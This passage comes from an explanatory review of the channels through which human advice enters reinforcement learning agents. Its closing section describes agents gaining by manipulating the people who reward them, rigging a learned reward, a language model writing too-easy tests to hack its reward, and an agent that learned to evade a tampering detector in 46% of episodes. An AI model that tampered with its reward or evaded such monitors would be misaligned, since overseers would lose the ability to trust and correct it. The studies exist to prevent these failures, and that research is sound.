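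0.1 / (p + 0.1)²

This multiplies the signal by about 8 for a word with a 1% probability and by about 0.3 for a word with a 50% probability.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning without a guide and 48.2 for imitating the guide before reinforcement learning. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a set of harder problems, its training reward fell to zero without a guide but rose steadily with one.

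A partial solution can help without the model learning to copy it. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the beginning of a correct solution and let it finish the problem. Training changed only how the model continued, and also included the original problems without hints. This is like starting the random robot closer to the goal in the long corridor, at cell 50, where its chance of success is 50% instead of 1%.

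Setlur and colleagues prove that adding these easier problems doesn't change which policies are best on the original ones. They assume that the partial solutions come from correct solutions, and that the model can represent a policy that produces those correct solutions. That policy gets full reward on both the original problems and the versions with hints, so any policy that does as well on the combined set must be optimal on the original problems.

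In the main experiments, the model supplied its own hints. The researchers chose problems that it almost never solved in 512 attempts, then sampled until it produced one correct solution to each. Training with hints reached the same reward twice as fast as imitating those solutions and then using reinforcement learning, even after counting the sampling needed to find them. It also raised final accuracy on the original training problems by more than 45 percentage points, to over three times that of the imitation method. Hints from a different model gave similar gains.

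Training only on problems with hints also made the model better at solving them without hints. A table can't generalise like this, because learning what to do in cell 50 doesn't change the entries for cell 1. A neural network's shared estimates can preserve a guide's bias, but they can also spread useful learning to situations the guide never covered. When a hint contained a poor strategy, the model still learned to reject it more efficiently than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

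## Are the four channels really separate?

The four channels overlap. Many systems use more than one, and methods from different channels can produce the same agent. For example, potential-based shaping changes the reward, but a designer can get the same result by changing the agent's initial value estimates.

### A reward that acts like a first guess

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, compares two Q-learners. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with the table

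Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)

Suppose both learners have the same experiences and learning rate. The second learner's entries are larger by Φ(s′) in the next state and by Φ(s) in the current one, so its error contains an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the shaping reward the first learner received. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and the argument applies again at the next step.

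In the corridor, take the earlier potentials of 3, 6 and 9 for the middle cells, with η = 1. One learner starts at zero and receives the shaping reward, while the other starts with the potentials in its table. After one walk straight to the goal, their entries are:

| Cell | Shaped: left | Shaped: right | Different start: left | Different start: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 3 | 5.4 |
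| 2 | 0 | 2.1 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The entry for right exceeds the entry for left by the same amount in both tables. Most rules for choosing actions, including ε-greedy, depend only on these differences, so the two robots choose each move with the same probability. A robot that chose each move with probability proportional to its entry would go right in cell 3 every time with the shaped table, but only 53% of the time with the other.

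*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict", because the proof fixes the sequence of experiences. But two learners that choose with the same probabilities are equally likely to produce any given sequence. Requiring a table is a more serious restriction, because a neural network can't always start with exactly the values a designer wants. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful for neural networks, since the potential can be any function of the state.

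The equivalence also means that the benefit of shaping depends on the table's starting values. With a perfect potential and a table of zeros, the corridor robot needed one wrong attempt in each cell. If every entry starts at −1 instead, the robot's first move right in a cell makes the entry for that move the highest there, so it may never need to try left. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that a perfect potential works best when the entries start slightly too low for the best actions.

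For a Q-learner with a table, potential-based shaping therefore has much the same effect as exploration guidance. It changes the early estimates, and so the moves the robot tries, but it doesn't change which policy is best. A flat bonus for moving right can change the best policy, so it is not equivalent to exploration guidance.

### Blocks and takeovers

A block with a penalty uses the action and reward channels together. The table shows what happens when the corridor robot chooses left in cell 1 and the penalty is 10. It also shows the value the robot learns for that move once its other values are correct.

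| | No penalty | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The move goes ahead | Falls, −10 | Falls, −20 |
| The person blocks it | Stays, 7.29 | Stays, −2.71 |

The robot needs the block to stay out of the hole and the penalty to learn a low value for the blocked move. Abel and colleagues list this kind of veto as an action method, but their own program also replaces the reward, so under their scheme the program belongs in the combined action-and-reward family.

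A takeover changes the robot's immediate action, but it can also guide exploration during training. If a person moves the robot right from cell 1, a Q-learner that uses only the task reward makes the same update as if the person had suggested the move and the robot had tried it. Liu et al. describe takeovers as a way to turn random exploration into structured data collection.

*UniIntervene++* keeps HIL-SERL's learning objective without adding an imitation term. A scheduling program decides whether the robot's policy or one of two automatic helpers has control. One helper steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and the other carries out a programmed plan. The scheduler receives a small penalty for calling a helper, but this penalty isn't part of the robot's own reward. The system also reserves periods without help, which show how well the robot can do alone. Over five tasks, it averaged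 89.7% success with a human intervention rate of 0.8%, compared with 83.7% and 54% for HIL-SERL.

Other systems use the same takeover in a second way. *Res-HIL* (2026) keeps the task reward but also penalises the last few robot steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the final one. Only the first few takeovers in an episode trigger penalties, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. Mo and colleagues object that most earlier reinforcement-learning systems use takeovers mainly as stored experience. In their own system, takeovers influence the policy directly.

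### Could everything be an observation?

A designer could also feed any of these signals to the agent as an observation. Taylor and colleagues would rather build in what advice means than make the agent discover it. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) share this preference in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* and consider making the agent discover the meaning an unnecessary handicap.

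Discovering it quickly gets harder as the table includes more human input. The corridor table has six entries, for two moves in each of three cells. Adding a button that the person may or may not press doubles this to 12. If the robot observes whether the person pressed the button at each of the last ten steps, the table has 6 × 2¹⁰ = 6,144 entries.

Some systems learn what a signal means in one problem and then use it in another. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes methods that treat instructions, such as gestures, as the states of a separate decision problem. Once the agent has learned which action a gesture stands for, the gesture can influence its policy in the main task. Standard algorithms can learn this way only if the person gives an instruction at every step.

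An observation can carry any information a person has, but it can't stop a dangerous move or supply an objective. If a person's "good" and "bad" are the robot's only source of reward and a designer presents them as a coloured light instead, the robot has no reward to maximise.

### How three classifications place the same methods

Abel and colleagues sort methods by whether a person alters the state, the action, the reward or a combination. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi sort them by four parts of the learning process: the reward function, the policy, the exploration process and the value function. Najar and Chetouani divide them into reward shaping, value shaping, policy shaping and decision biasing. Decision biasing affects only the action chosen at that moment.

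| Method | Four channels | Abel and colleagues | Arzate Cruz and Igarashi | Najar and Chetouani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Reward | Reward | Reward function or exploration process | Reward or value shaping |
| COACH | Reward | Reward | Policy or reward function | Policy shaping |
| Advise | Action | Excluded | Policy or exploration process | Policy shaping |
| Action biasing | Exploration | Excluded | Exploration process | Policy shaping |
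| Thomaz and Breazeal's guidance | Exploration | Action | Exploration process | Decision biasing |

Abel and colleagues explicitly place TAMER under reward. They exclude any method that depends on the agent's learning algorithm, citing Advise as an example. The other three entries in their column come from applying the same rules. Action biasing is excluded because the human bonus has to enter the agent's comparison of Q-values, which a program outside the agent can't access.

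Binary critique, in which a person labels an action "right" or "wrong", causes the most confusion. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi assign it to exploration because, they argue, a "wrong" label generally removes an action from the agent's options, which biases action selection rather than the policy. Yet their summary table lists the Advise paper under policy. Their argument also doesn't fit Advise well. If labels are 80% reliable, one "wrong" label lowers the probability that an action is best from 50% to 20%, but the agent can still choose it.

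Najar and Chetouani classify Advise as policy shaping because it infers a policy from the labels and multiplies it by the agent's own policy. The labels never change the agent's Q-values, so both descriptions are partly right. The disagreement is about whether "policy" means what the agent has learned from the task or the rule it uses to choose actions.

TAMER is also hard to place, because it uses a discount of 0, which makes an action's reward equal to its value. COACH doesn't fit the reward channel perfectly either, since it uses feedback only to adjust the policy.

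The boundary between reward and value is also unclear for shaping. All three classifications treat potential-based shaping as a reward method, but Arzate Cruz and Igarashi put starting Q-values under the value function. They describe a system by Brys and colleagues that turns an expert's demonstrations into a potential, then uses it both to set the starting values and to shape the reward. Abel and colleagues use the equivalence between potential-based shaping and setting starting values. Their program can't access the agent's internals to set those values, so it shapes the reward to get a limited version of the same effect.

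### What the four channels leave out

Imitation, as in HG-DAgger, doesn't fit any of the four channels, because the robot copies a person's actions without using reward or learning from results. Recordings of the same actions could still enter through the exploration channel, as experience for an off-policy learner, or through the reward channel, as evidence of what the person values. Najar and Chetouani leave demonstrations out of their survey because they define advice as something a teacher can communicate without performing the task.

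A person can also change the agent's values directly. Najar and Chetouani describe systems in which people write rules such as "if this condition holds, the value of this action is at least 1". In ReF-HIL, Luo and colleagues let a person mark states from which the robot can't recover, and use the marks as training targets for its value estimates. In the corridor, a person could write −10 into the entry for going left from cell 1 so that the robot avoids its first fall. If that number were wrong, the robot could still correct it through experience, unless a rule rewrote the entry after every update.

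Bignold and colleagues also include changes to the agent's settings. A person who sees an agent repeating itself might temporarily raise its exploration rate. Changing the discount factor is more drastic because it alters how the agent weighs immediate rewards against later ones.

People also choose the tasks, simulators and curricula (sequences of increasingly difficult tasks) that an agent trains on. Some of these choices fit the exploration channel. For example, random moves take the corridor robot to the goal before the hole three times out of four if it starts in cell 3, but only once in four if it starts in cell 1. Starting the robot in cell 3 and then moving the start further back changes which experiences it gathers, but doesn't change the true values.

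Changing how the environment works is different. Bignold and colleagues give the examples of lowering gravity and lowering the maximum driving speed, which a designer can later restore to normal. Suppose a designer replaces the corridor's hole with a wall for training. Moving left from cell 1 then leaves the robot where it is, and it learns a value of 7.29 for that move. It learned the same value when a person blocked the move without telling it, because the robot can't distinguish the wall from the person using its observations alone.

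Abel and colleagues count training in a simulator as state manipulation. But a simulator can also supply different rewards and consequences, so "change of environment" is a clearer label.

### What the person says and where it enters

Very different kinds of feedback can enter through the reward channel. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and switching it off as choices that reveal the reward a person has in mind. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies this idea to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions, covering the person, the interface and the model. Their framework uses all of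 this feedback to train a reward model.

One message can also enter through several channels, as the signal from the single button in the corridor did. Najar and Chetouani argue that methods designed to use judgments of past actions could equally well use instructions about future ones, and vice versa. Bignold and colleagues separate the form of the advice, such as a yes-or-no answer or a rule, from the way it modifies the agent.

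There is therefore a strong case for classifying the message separately from its entry point, although some combinations are impossible. A verdict on a completed move can't block that move, and a comparison of two recorded clips can't steer a robot while it is moving. Takeovers also require a third distinction, between what the input changes at the time and how the agent later learns from it.

| System | What the person provides | What changes at the time | How the agent learns from it |
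|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | A takeover | The action | Copies the person's actions |
| HIL-SERL | A takeover | The action | Uses the steps as experience, scored by the task reward |
| RLIF | A takeover | The action | Receives −1 for its last move before the takeover |
| TAMER | A verdict on a recent action | Nothing | Predicts approval for each action |
| Reddy and colleagues' shared autonomy | A steering command | The observation, and often the action | Learns what commands imply about the goal |

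The label "action channel" fits HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF equally well, although bad steering harms HG-DAgger far more than RLIF.

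## Which channel makes best use of the same human advice?

A fair test of which channel is better keeps the advice the same and changes only where it enters the agent. Comparing TAMER with HIL-SERL wouldn't do this, because people give the two systems different kinds of input.

Knox and Stone compared eight ways of using the same human feedback in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They froze an approval model, Ĥ, that a TAMER agent had learned from a person, and used it to help a new agent that learned from the environment reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they tested the four most successful ways again, this time on two tasks.

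### Four ways to use one approval model

| Method | Formula | Where Ĥ has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | The reward |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | Action choice and value updates |
| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | Action choice only |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ | Action choice only |

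The weight β sets how much the approval model counts. It shrinks after each episode in every method except Q augmentation.

Suppose that in the original corridor Ĥ is 1 for every move right and 0 for every move left. The robot is a Q-learner that explores enough to try every move, and β stays at 3 (0.5 for control sharing). It eventually learns these values in cell 3:

| Method | Value of left | Value of right |
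|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 14.21 | 13 |
| Q augmentation (value plus advice) | 8.1 | 10 |
| Action biasing | 8.1 | 10 |
| Control sharing | 8.1 | 10 |

With reward shaping, the robot turns back from the goal, as it did with the flat bonus of 3. With the other three methods, the robot still learns the true values. When Q augmentation is used with a table, the advice only changes where learning starts, much as potential-based shaping does.

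Action biasing and control sharing respond differently to bad advice. Suppose the robot already knows the true values, but Ĥ is 1 for left and 0 for right in cell 1. With action biasing, left scores −10 + 3 = −7, below right's 8.1, so the robot goes right. With control sharing, it goes left into the hole on half its visits to that cell.

### Results on two small tasks

In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top of the hill. Knox and Stone ran each method at least 40 times, for 500 episodes each time, with approval models from two trainers, one typical of a group of 19 and the other the best of them. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step. Those runs lasted 150 episodes and used a single approval model that one of the researchers had trained. The base algorithm was SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that also updates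 the values of recent earlier moves.

A method succeeded fully if it earned more reward than SARSA(λ) alone and more than an agent that simply followed Ĥ, both over the whole run and at the end of it.

| Method | Mountain Car | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Met all four | Met all four |
| Control sharing | Met all four | Met all four |
| Q augmentation | Met three | Met all four, but did significantly worse than the two methods above |
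| Reward shaping | Met three | No significant difference from SARSA(λ) alone |

On Mountain Car, Q augmentation and reward shaping missed only the criterion of earning more than the approval-only agent over the whole run.

These results use the best β for each method, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. The researchers therefore also compared how each method did at its worst β, how wide its useful range was, and whether any one β worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

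Knox and Stone attribute the ranking to what each method changes. Designers usually add human reward to guide exploration, but it does so only indirectly, by "precariously tampering with the reward signal". Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and leave the agent to learn its values from the environment. SARSA's values still reflect the guidance, but this effect fades as β does. Q augmentation changes both action choice and the update, and its results fell in between.

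Knox and Stone dropped four methods after 2010. One gave the agent Ĥ(s, a) as an extra input, much like the state channel, and consistently did worse than giving no advice. The agent calculated each value as a weighted sum of its inputs, so correcting the weight on this input after one step changed its estimates everywhere.

Another of the eight methods turned approval into a potential, using the highest approval available in each state, and had the least effect. Knox and Stone suggest that approval mostly indicates which action is better in a state, not which state is better. In the corridor, a person who approves of going right in every cell gives all three cells the same potential. Knox and Stone's formula leaves out the discount, so moving between those cells earns no bonus.

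Nearly every method also did better when the agent's values started low. As with takeovers, high starting values can make untried moves look better than the advised ones.

The evidence for this ranking is narrow, covering two small tasks, three approval models and one base algorithm. The Mountain Car trainers had also given their feedback to agents that considered only immediate approval. None of the eight methods let a person block the agent's actions or take over control live.

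### Training and learning at the same time

In those experiments, the person finished training before the agent started learning from the environment. If a person can step in at any point, a β that only shrinks no longer works. Knox and Stone's later method raises β in situations where the person has recently trained the agent:

β = c × (e · f) / (sum of the entries in f)

Here f is a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1, that describes the current situation. The list e has one entry per feature, which records how recently the person trained the agent when that feature was present. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and c is the maximum weight. Each step of training adds 0.2f to e, with each entry capped at 1. Each step without training shrinks every entry by a fixed factor.

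Suppose the corridor has one feature per cell, and the person trains the robot on only three moves, all from cell 3. Ignoring shrinkage between visits, β is 0.6c in cell 3 and still 0 in cells 1 and 2. The robot follows the person's advice in cell 3 for a while, then gradually returns to its own values. In larger tasks the features overlap, so training also affects similar situations.

One of the researchers trained agents this way, starting either at the first episode or after 20 episodes of Mountain Car or 25 of Cart Pole. Sessions took about 8 minutes for Mountain Car and 15 for Cart Pole. Action biasing and control sharing both beat SARSA(λ) alone in every condition, and even their weakest result on Cart Pole was almost twice SARSA(λ)'s reward. Training from the start helped most. With only three runs per condition, the differences are too uncertain to call significant.

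Control sharing switches abruptly between two policies, and the resulting erratic behaviour makes it harder for a trainer to give clear feedback.

### Letting the agent choose the method

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that learns which of the four methods to use. It keeps a score w for each method, based on the environment reward from past episodes, and picks a method for the next episode with probability

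P(method) ∝ e^(5w)

If two methods have scores of 8.1 and 7.9, the agent picks the first 73% of the time. After each episode, it moves the scores towards the reward it just earned. Methods that would probably have chosen the same actions get a larger share of the correction, so the agent can learn about several methods from one episode.

The experiments used a small Pac-Man grid and Cart-Pole. Each piece of advice gave the recommended action +10 and every other action −10. The simulated humans varied in how often they gave advice and how often it was correct.

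When advice came at every step in Pac-Man and was right 55% of the time, action biasing and control sharing beat reward shaping and Q augmentation, which did no better than plain Q-learning. In Cart-Pole, all four methods did badly when advice was right half the time, and control sharing never settled on a policy. When advice was right 51% of the time, reward shaping slightly outperformed Q-learning. Yu and colleagues conclude that the old ranking reverses when advice is error-prone.

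The number of actions helps explain the difference between the games. Pac-Man has four moves, so advice that is right 55% of the time is far better than a random guess, while Cart-Pole has two, so advice that is right 50% of the time is no better than guessing. Reward shaping can also average out mistakes. At 51% accuracy, the average bonus for the better action is 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2, and the agent can learn this small advantage over repeated updates. Action biasing applies the full 10 points to each decision, whether the advice is right or wrong. Knox and Stone's methods used an approval model fitted to many pieces of feedback, which would already have averaged out some of the errors.

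Ten volunteers then trained agents five times each, in runs of 60 to 90 minutes, giving advice on about 1% of steps. In Pac-Man, the two methods that influence action choice again beat the other two. The adaptive agent did best and chose action biasing most often. In Cart-Pole, every individual method was only slightly better than Q-learning, and the adaptive agent chose each about equally often. The volunteers' advice also worked better than the simulated human's in Pac-Man. The simulated human marked any departure from one winning strategy as wrong, whereas the volunteers accepted several strategies.

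### Steering and judging at once

A person may also have to use two channels at once. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) asked 13 people to train a simulated humanoid robot. The robot's right arm bent and straightened on a fixed schedule, and the agent had to make the left arm match it.

Each participant wore an armband that measured muscle activity, and flexed their wrist whenever the right arm bent. The agent observed the muscle signal and the angle of its left elbow, but not the right arm. Participants could also press keys to add 1 to the environment reward or subtract 0.5 from it. They did the task with that signal alone, with the reward keys alone, and with both.

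Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. People tended to give less feedback when they also had to control the muscle signal, though this difference wasn't significant either. Several said doing both was hard. Feedback also dropped whenever the arm moved, because people were busy correcting their own wrist position.

The experiment can't show whether the state or reward channel makes better use of human advice. In the reward-only condition, the agent still received a muscle signal, supplied by a program, because it had no other information about the right arm. The task was also easy enough for every agent to learn from the environment reward. Mathewson and Pilarski report that human feedback significantly improved learning in their earlier work on a harder version.

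### Does the ranking hold for newer systems?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Knox and Stone's comparison with human trainers. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) extended action biasing to deep neural networks, but according to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), it used simulated feedback in grid worlds and had no reward-shaping agent for comparison.

In the closest recent test, the teacher is a program rather than a person. Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, trained agents with PPO to defend a simulated computer network. The teacher, an agent with 100 episodes of training, recommended an action at each step, and the researchers supplied this advice through four different channels. They ran each version ten times.

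| Where the advice entered | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward: a bonus of up to 2.5 for following it | No noticeable gain |
| Observation: the recommended action as an extra input | No noticeable gain |
| Action choice: other actions became less likely | High reward from the start (about 50), with a dip to about 40 as the help faded |
| Imitation: training made the recommended action more likely | Matched the teacher after about 20 episodes, compared with 110 for an agent without advice |

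This fits the old ranking, since influencing action choice helped and reward shaping didn't. Imitation, which Knox and Stone didn't test, did best. But the agent without advice caught up with the imitating agents after about 180 episodes, so the gains were temporary.

*Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) then tested combinations. When the bonus was added to the extra input, the agent still didn't learn what the input meant. Combining the extra input with control over action choice helped at first, but performance fell below that of an unadvised agent when the control ended. Control over action choice combined with imitation let the agent start fast and move smoothly to learning alone. With a language model as the teacher, this combination reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner than PPO alone.

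In other systems, advice has worked as an observation. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) reports that hints from a language model raised success rates by a relative 71% at most. *RoboThink* (2026) found that simply adding an AI agent's feedback to the instruction made a robot policy worse. The policy improved after it had learned through imitation how to use such feedback, even on tasks outside that training.

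Results for reward shaping also depend on how it is done. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) put a language model's advice directly into the Q-values and reported a 254% improvement over reward shaping with language models across 20 environments. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a study of simulated driving, adding a language model's scores to the reward made the car much slower than one without advice, but giving the scores and the environment reward equal weight made it faster.

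A designer may still prefer reward shaping for safety. *Ask the Expert* (2026), another study of network defence, uses a language model's suggestions only to add a bonus to the reward during training. A wrong suggestion can't replace the agent's action, and it can add only a limited amount to any one reward. Small bonuses can add up, as the corridor's loops show, so these suggestions expire after a set time.

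The same question applies to written feedback for language models. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer a problem, receive a critique and try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second answer but hardly changed the first. The models had learned to use a critique as an observation, which doesn't help a user who wants a good answer on the first attempt.

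One solution trains the model to give its revised answer when shown the original question without the critique. It scores each revision against the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight revisions are correct, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Comparing the revisions only with each other would give them all an advantage of 0. This method beat standard reinforcement learning without critiques on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

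Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the feedback as an input but change what it means. They train a model to produce each response given both the instruction and the feedback that the response received. Afterwards, a user can put in the feedback they would like to give, such as "correct and efficient". The ideal result is

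new probability of a response ∝ original probability × probability that it earns this feedback

Suppose a model gives a clumsy answer 90% of the time and an elegant one 10% of the time, and a certain kind of praise goes to 10% of the clumsy answers and 80% of the elegant ones. Asking the model for a response that earns this praise raises the elegant answer's probability from 10% to 47%. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat strong methods that first turn feedback into a score.

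## Which channels give the agent a reason to influence the person?

An agent that maximises its long-run return can gain by changing a person's signal if its actions affect the signal and the signal affects its return. Human reward always affects the return. Observations and overrides affect it in some designs, but advice about exploration usually doesn't. Having a reason to influence someone means only that the highest-return policy includes doing so. Training can push the agent towards that policy even if nobody intended it.

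*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a diagram to test whether an agent can gain by influencing a quantity. Arrows run from each quantity to everything it directly affects. An agent, however capable, can gain by influencing a quantity only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that quantity, to a reward. Even then, whether it gains depends on the probabilities and rewards involved.

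### Changing the score

Suppose a person in the original corridor hands out the reward at the goal. The robot can play a jingle, which takes one step and puts the person in such a good mood that they later give 20 instead of 10. Walking straight to the goal is worth 8.1, but playing the jingle first is worth 0.9 × 0.81 × 20 = 14.58. The jingle is worthwhile if it raises the final reward by more than about 11%, which is enough to make up for the one-step delay.

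Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering for cases where an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects this mistake. Two other squares switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

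One remedy is to have the agent score its plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing directly from changing its future reward function. The result depends on how the agent predicts its own behaviour. If it takes into account that a corrected version of itself would collect diamonds, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user or use the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds. However, this second agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or to prepare for future corrections.

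An agent can also tamper with the information its reward function receives. In a second version of the example, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are, which it forms from everything it has seen and done. A fake picture then may not change the reward, but the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

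### Rigging a learned reward

Many agents pursue a reward function while still learning it from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a robot that asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. On a small grid, collecting money earns 10 if the robot should be a banker, and collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if it should be a doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1. The money, the stethoscope and the father are each one step from the start, and the mother is two steps away.

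The first answer the robot hears fixes its reward function. If it asks nobody, its reward function gives each career half the weight. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct and compare the ordinary robot with one whose reward function always follows what she would say.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary robot does | Return by its own reward function | Return by the mother's answer | Return of the comparison robot |
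|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the parents are certain to disagree, the ordinary robot can choose its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask. It walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, and so loses 0.4 in reward whichever career is right. When both parents would say "doctor", the robot scores higher on its own reward function if it never asks.

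Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it learns. In the last row of the table, both parents are equally likely to say "banker", so the robot can't change the average by choosing which parent to ask. But it can still ask the nearer parent instead of the right one. A stricter condition, uninfluenceability, requires the learned reward to depend only on facts outside the agent's control.

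The comparison robot meets this condition because its reward depends on what would have happened under a fixed policy of going to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an agent told to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could write its own message, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what that person would have written.

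This remedy requires designers to decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the person wouldn't have made it under the fixed policy.

### Looking only one step ahead

A simpler way to remove the reason for playing the jingle is to set the discount factor to 0, so that later rewards don't affect earlier actions. Playing the jingle brings no immediate reward, so the larger prize at the goal no longer matters. The person then has to approve or disapprove of each move according to where it is likely to lead, as a TAMER trainer does.

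Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this combination "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In one of their environments, a language model writes tests and then code that has to pass them. If every step is rewarded for success at the end, the model can gain by writing tests that are too easy. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests comes from an overseer's judgement of them, and passing them later adds nothing to it. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps.

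The drawback is that the agent depends on the overseer's foresight. A person who doesn't know where the corridor's goal is can't give useful approval in cell 1, but ordinary Q-learning could find the goal by trial and error.

Looking only one step ahead also fails to remove the robot's reason to influence the person if an action changes its own rating. Suppose the person would normally rate right at 1, the jingle at 0 and left at −1, but hearing the jingle adds 3 to any rating they give at that moment. The jingle then gets 3, so even a robot with a discount of 0 will play it.

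### Rating a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) breaks this link by having the person rate a separately drawn action instead of the one the agent carries out. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the person about the other. If the corridor robot is equally likely to draw each of its three actions, the two will be the same a third of the time.

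| Action | Normal rating | Rating if the robot asks about the action it takes | Average rating if it asks about a separate draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jingle | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Left | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With separate draws, the person is in a good mood for a third of the questions about each action. Every action's average rating rises by 1, so right still ranks highest. Uesato and colleagues prove that their method prevents this kind of tampering from changing the ranking of actions, as long as the tampering adds the same amount to every rating.

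The guarantee fails if an action improves only its own rating. If the jingle instead made the person fond of jingles, adding 6 only to ratings of jingles, its average would be 6/3 = 2, above the 1 for right. In this example, right would have the higher average only if the robot played the jingle less than one time in six.

The experiment on decoupled approval used a 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, and the agent can move the blocks. A large gap between the feedback sent and the feedback received counted as tampering. The policy-gradient agents in the table adjust action probabilities directly, as COACH does.

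| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

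Making agents look only one step ahead removed most of the tampering. These agents no longer went out of their way to reach the blocks, but still used any they came across. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and decoupled agents trained with policy gradients tampered at the same rate as the agent whose rewards were secure.

The tampering detector caught every case when the researchers tried it on a separate agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

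A trained program supplied the approval in these experiments, and most agents trained for about 100 million steps. A person would have to rate actions the agent didn't take, without seeing what they would have led to. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harder than rating what the agent does.

### Observing a person whose preferences can change

On the state channel, the person's signal might only give the agent information. In the corridor version where the ends swap at random and the person points the lever correctly 80% of the time, persuading the person to point it the other way doesn't move the goal. But the robot can gain by getting the person to point the lever more accurately. If ringing a bell for one step made the person fully reliable, the average return would be 0.9 × 9.05, or about 8.1, compared with 6.68 for a robot that counts readings.

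Everitt and colleagues show that whenever a signal affects reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing the signal only by making it more informative. Such influence is often welcome, but they warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to find out what they want.

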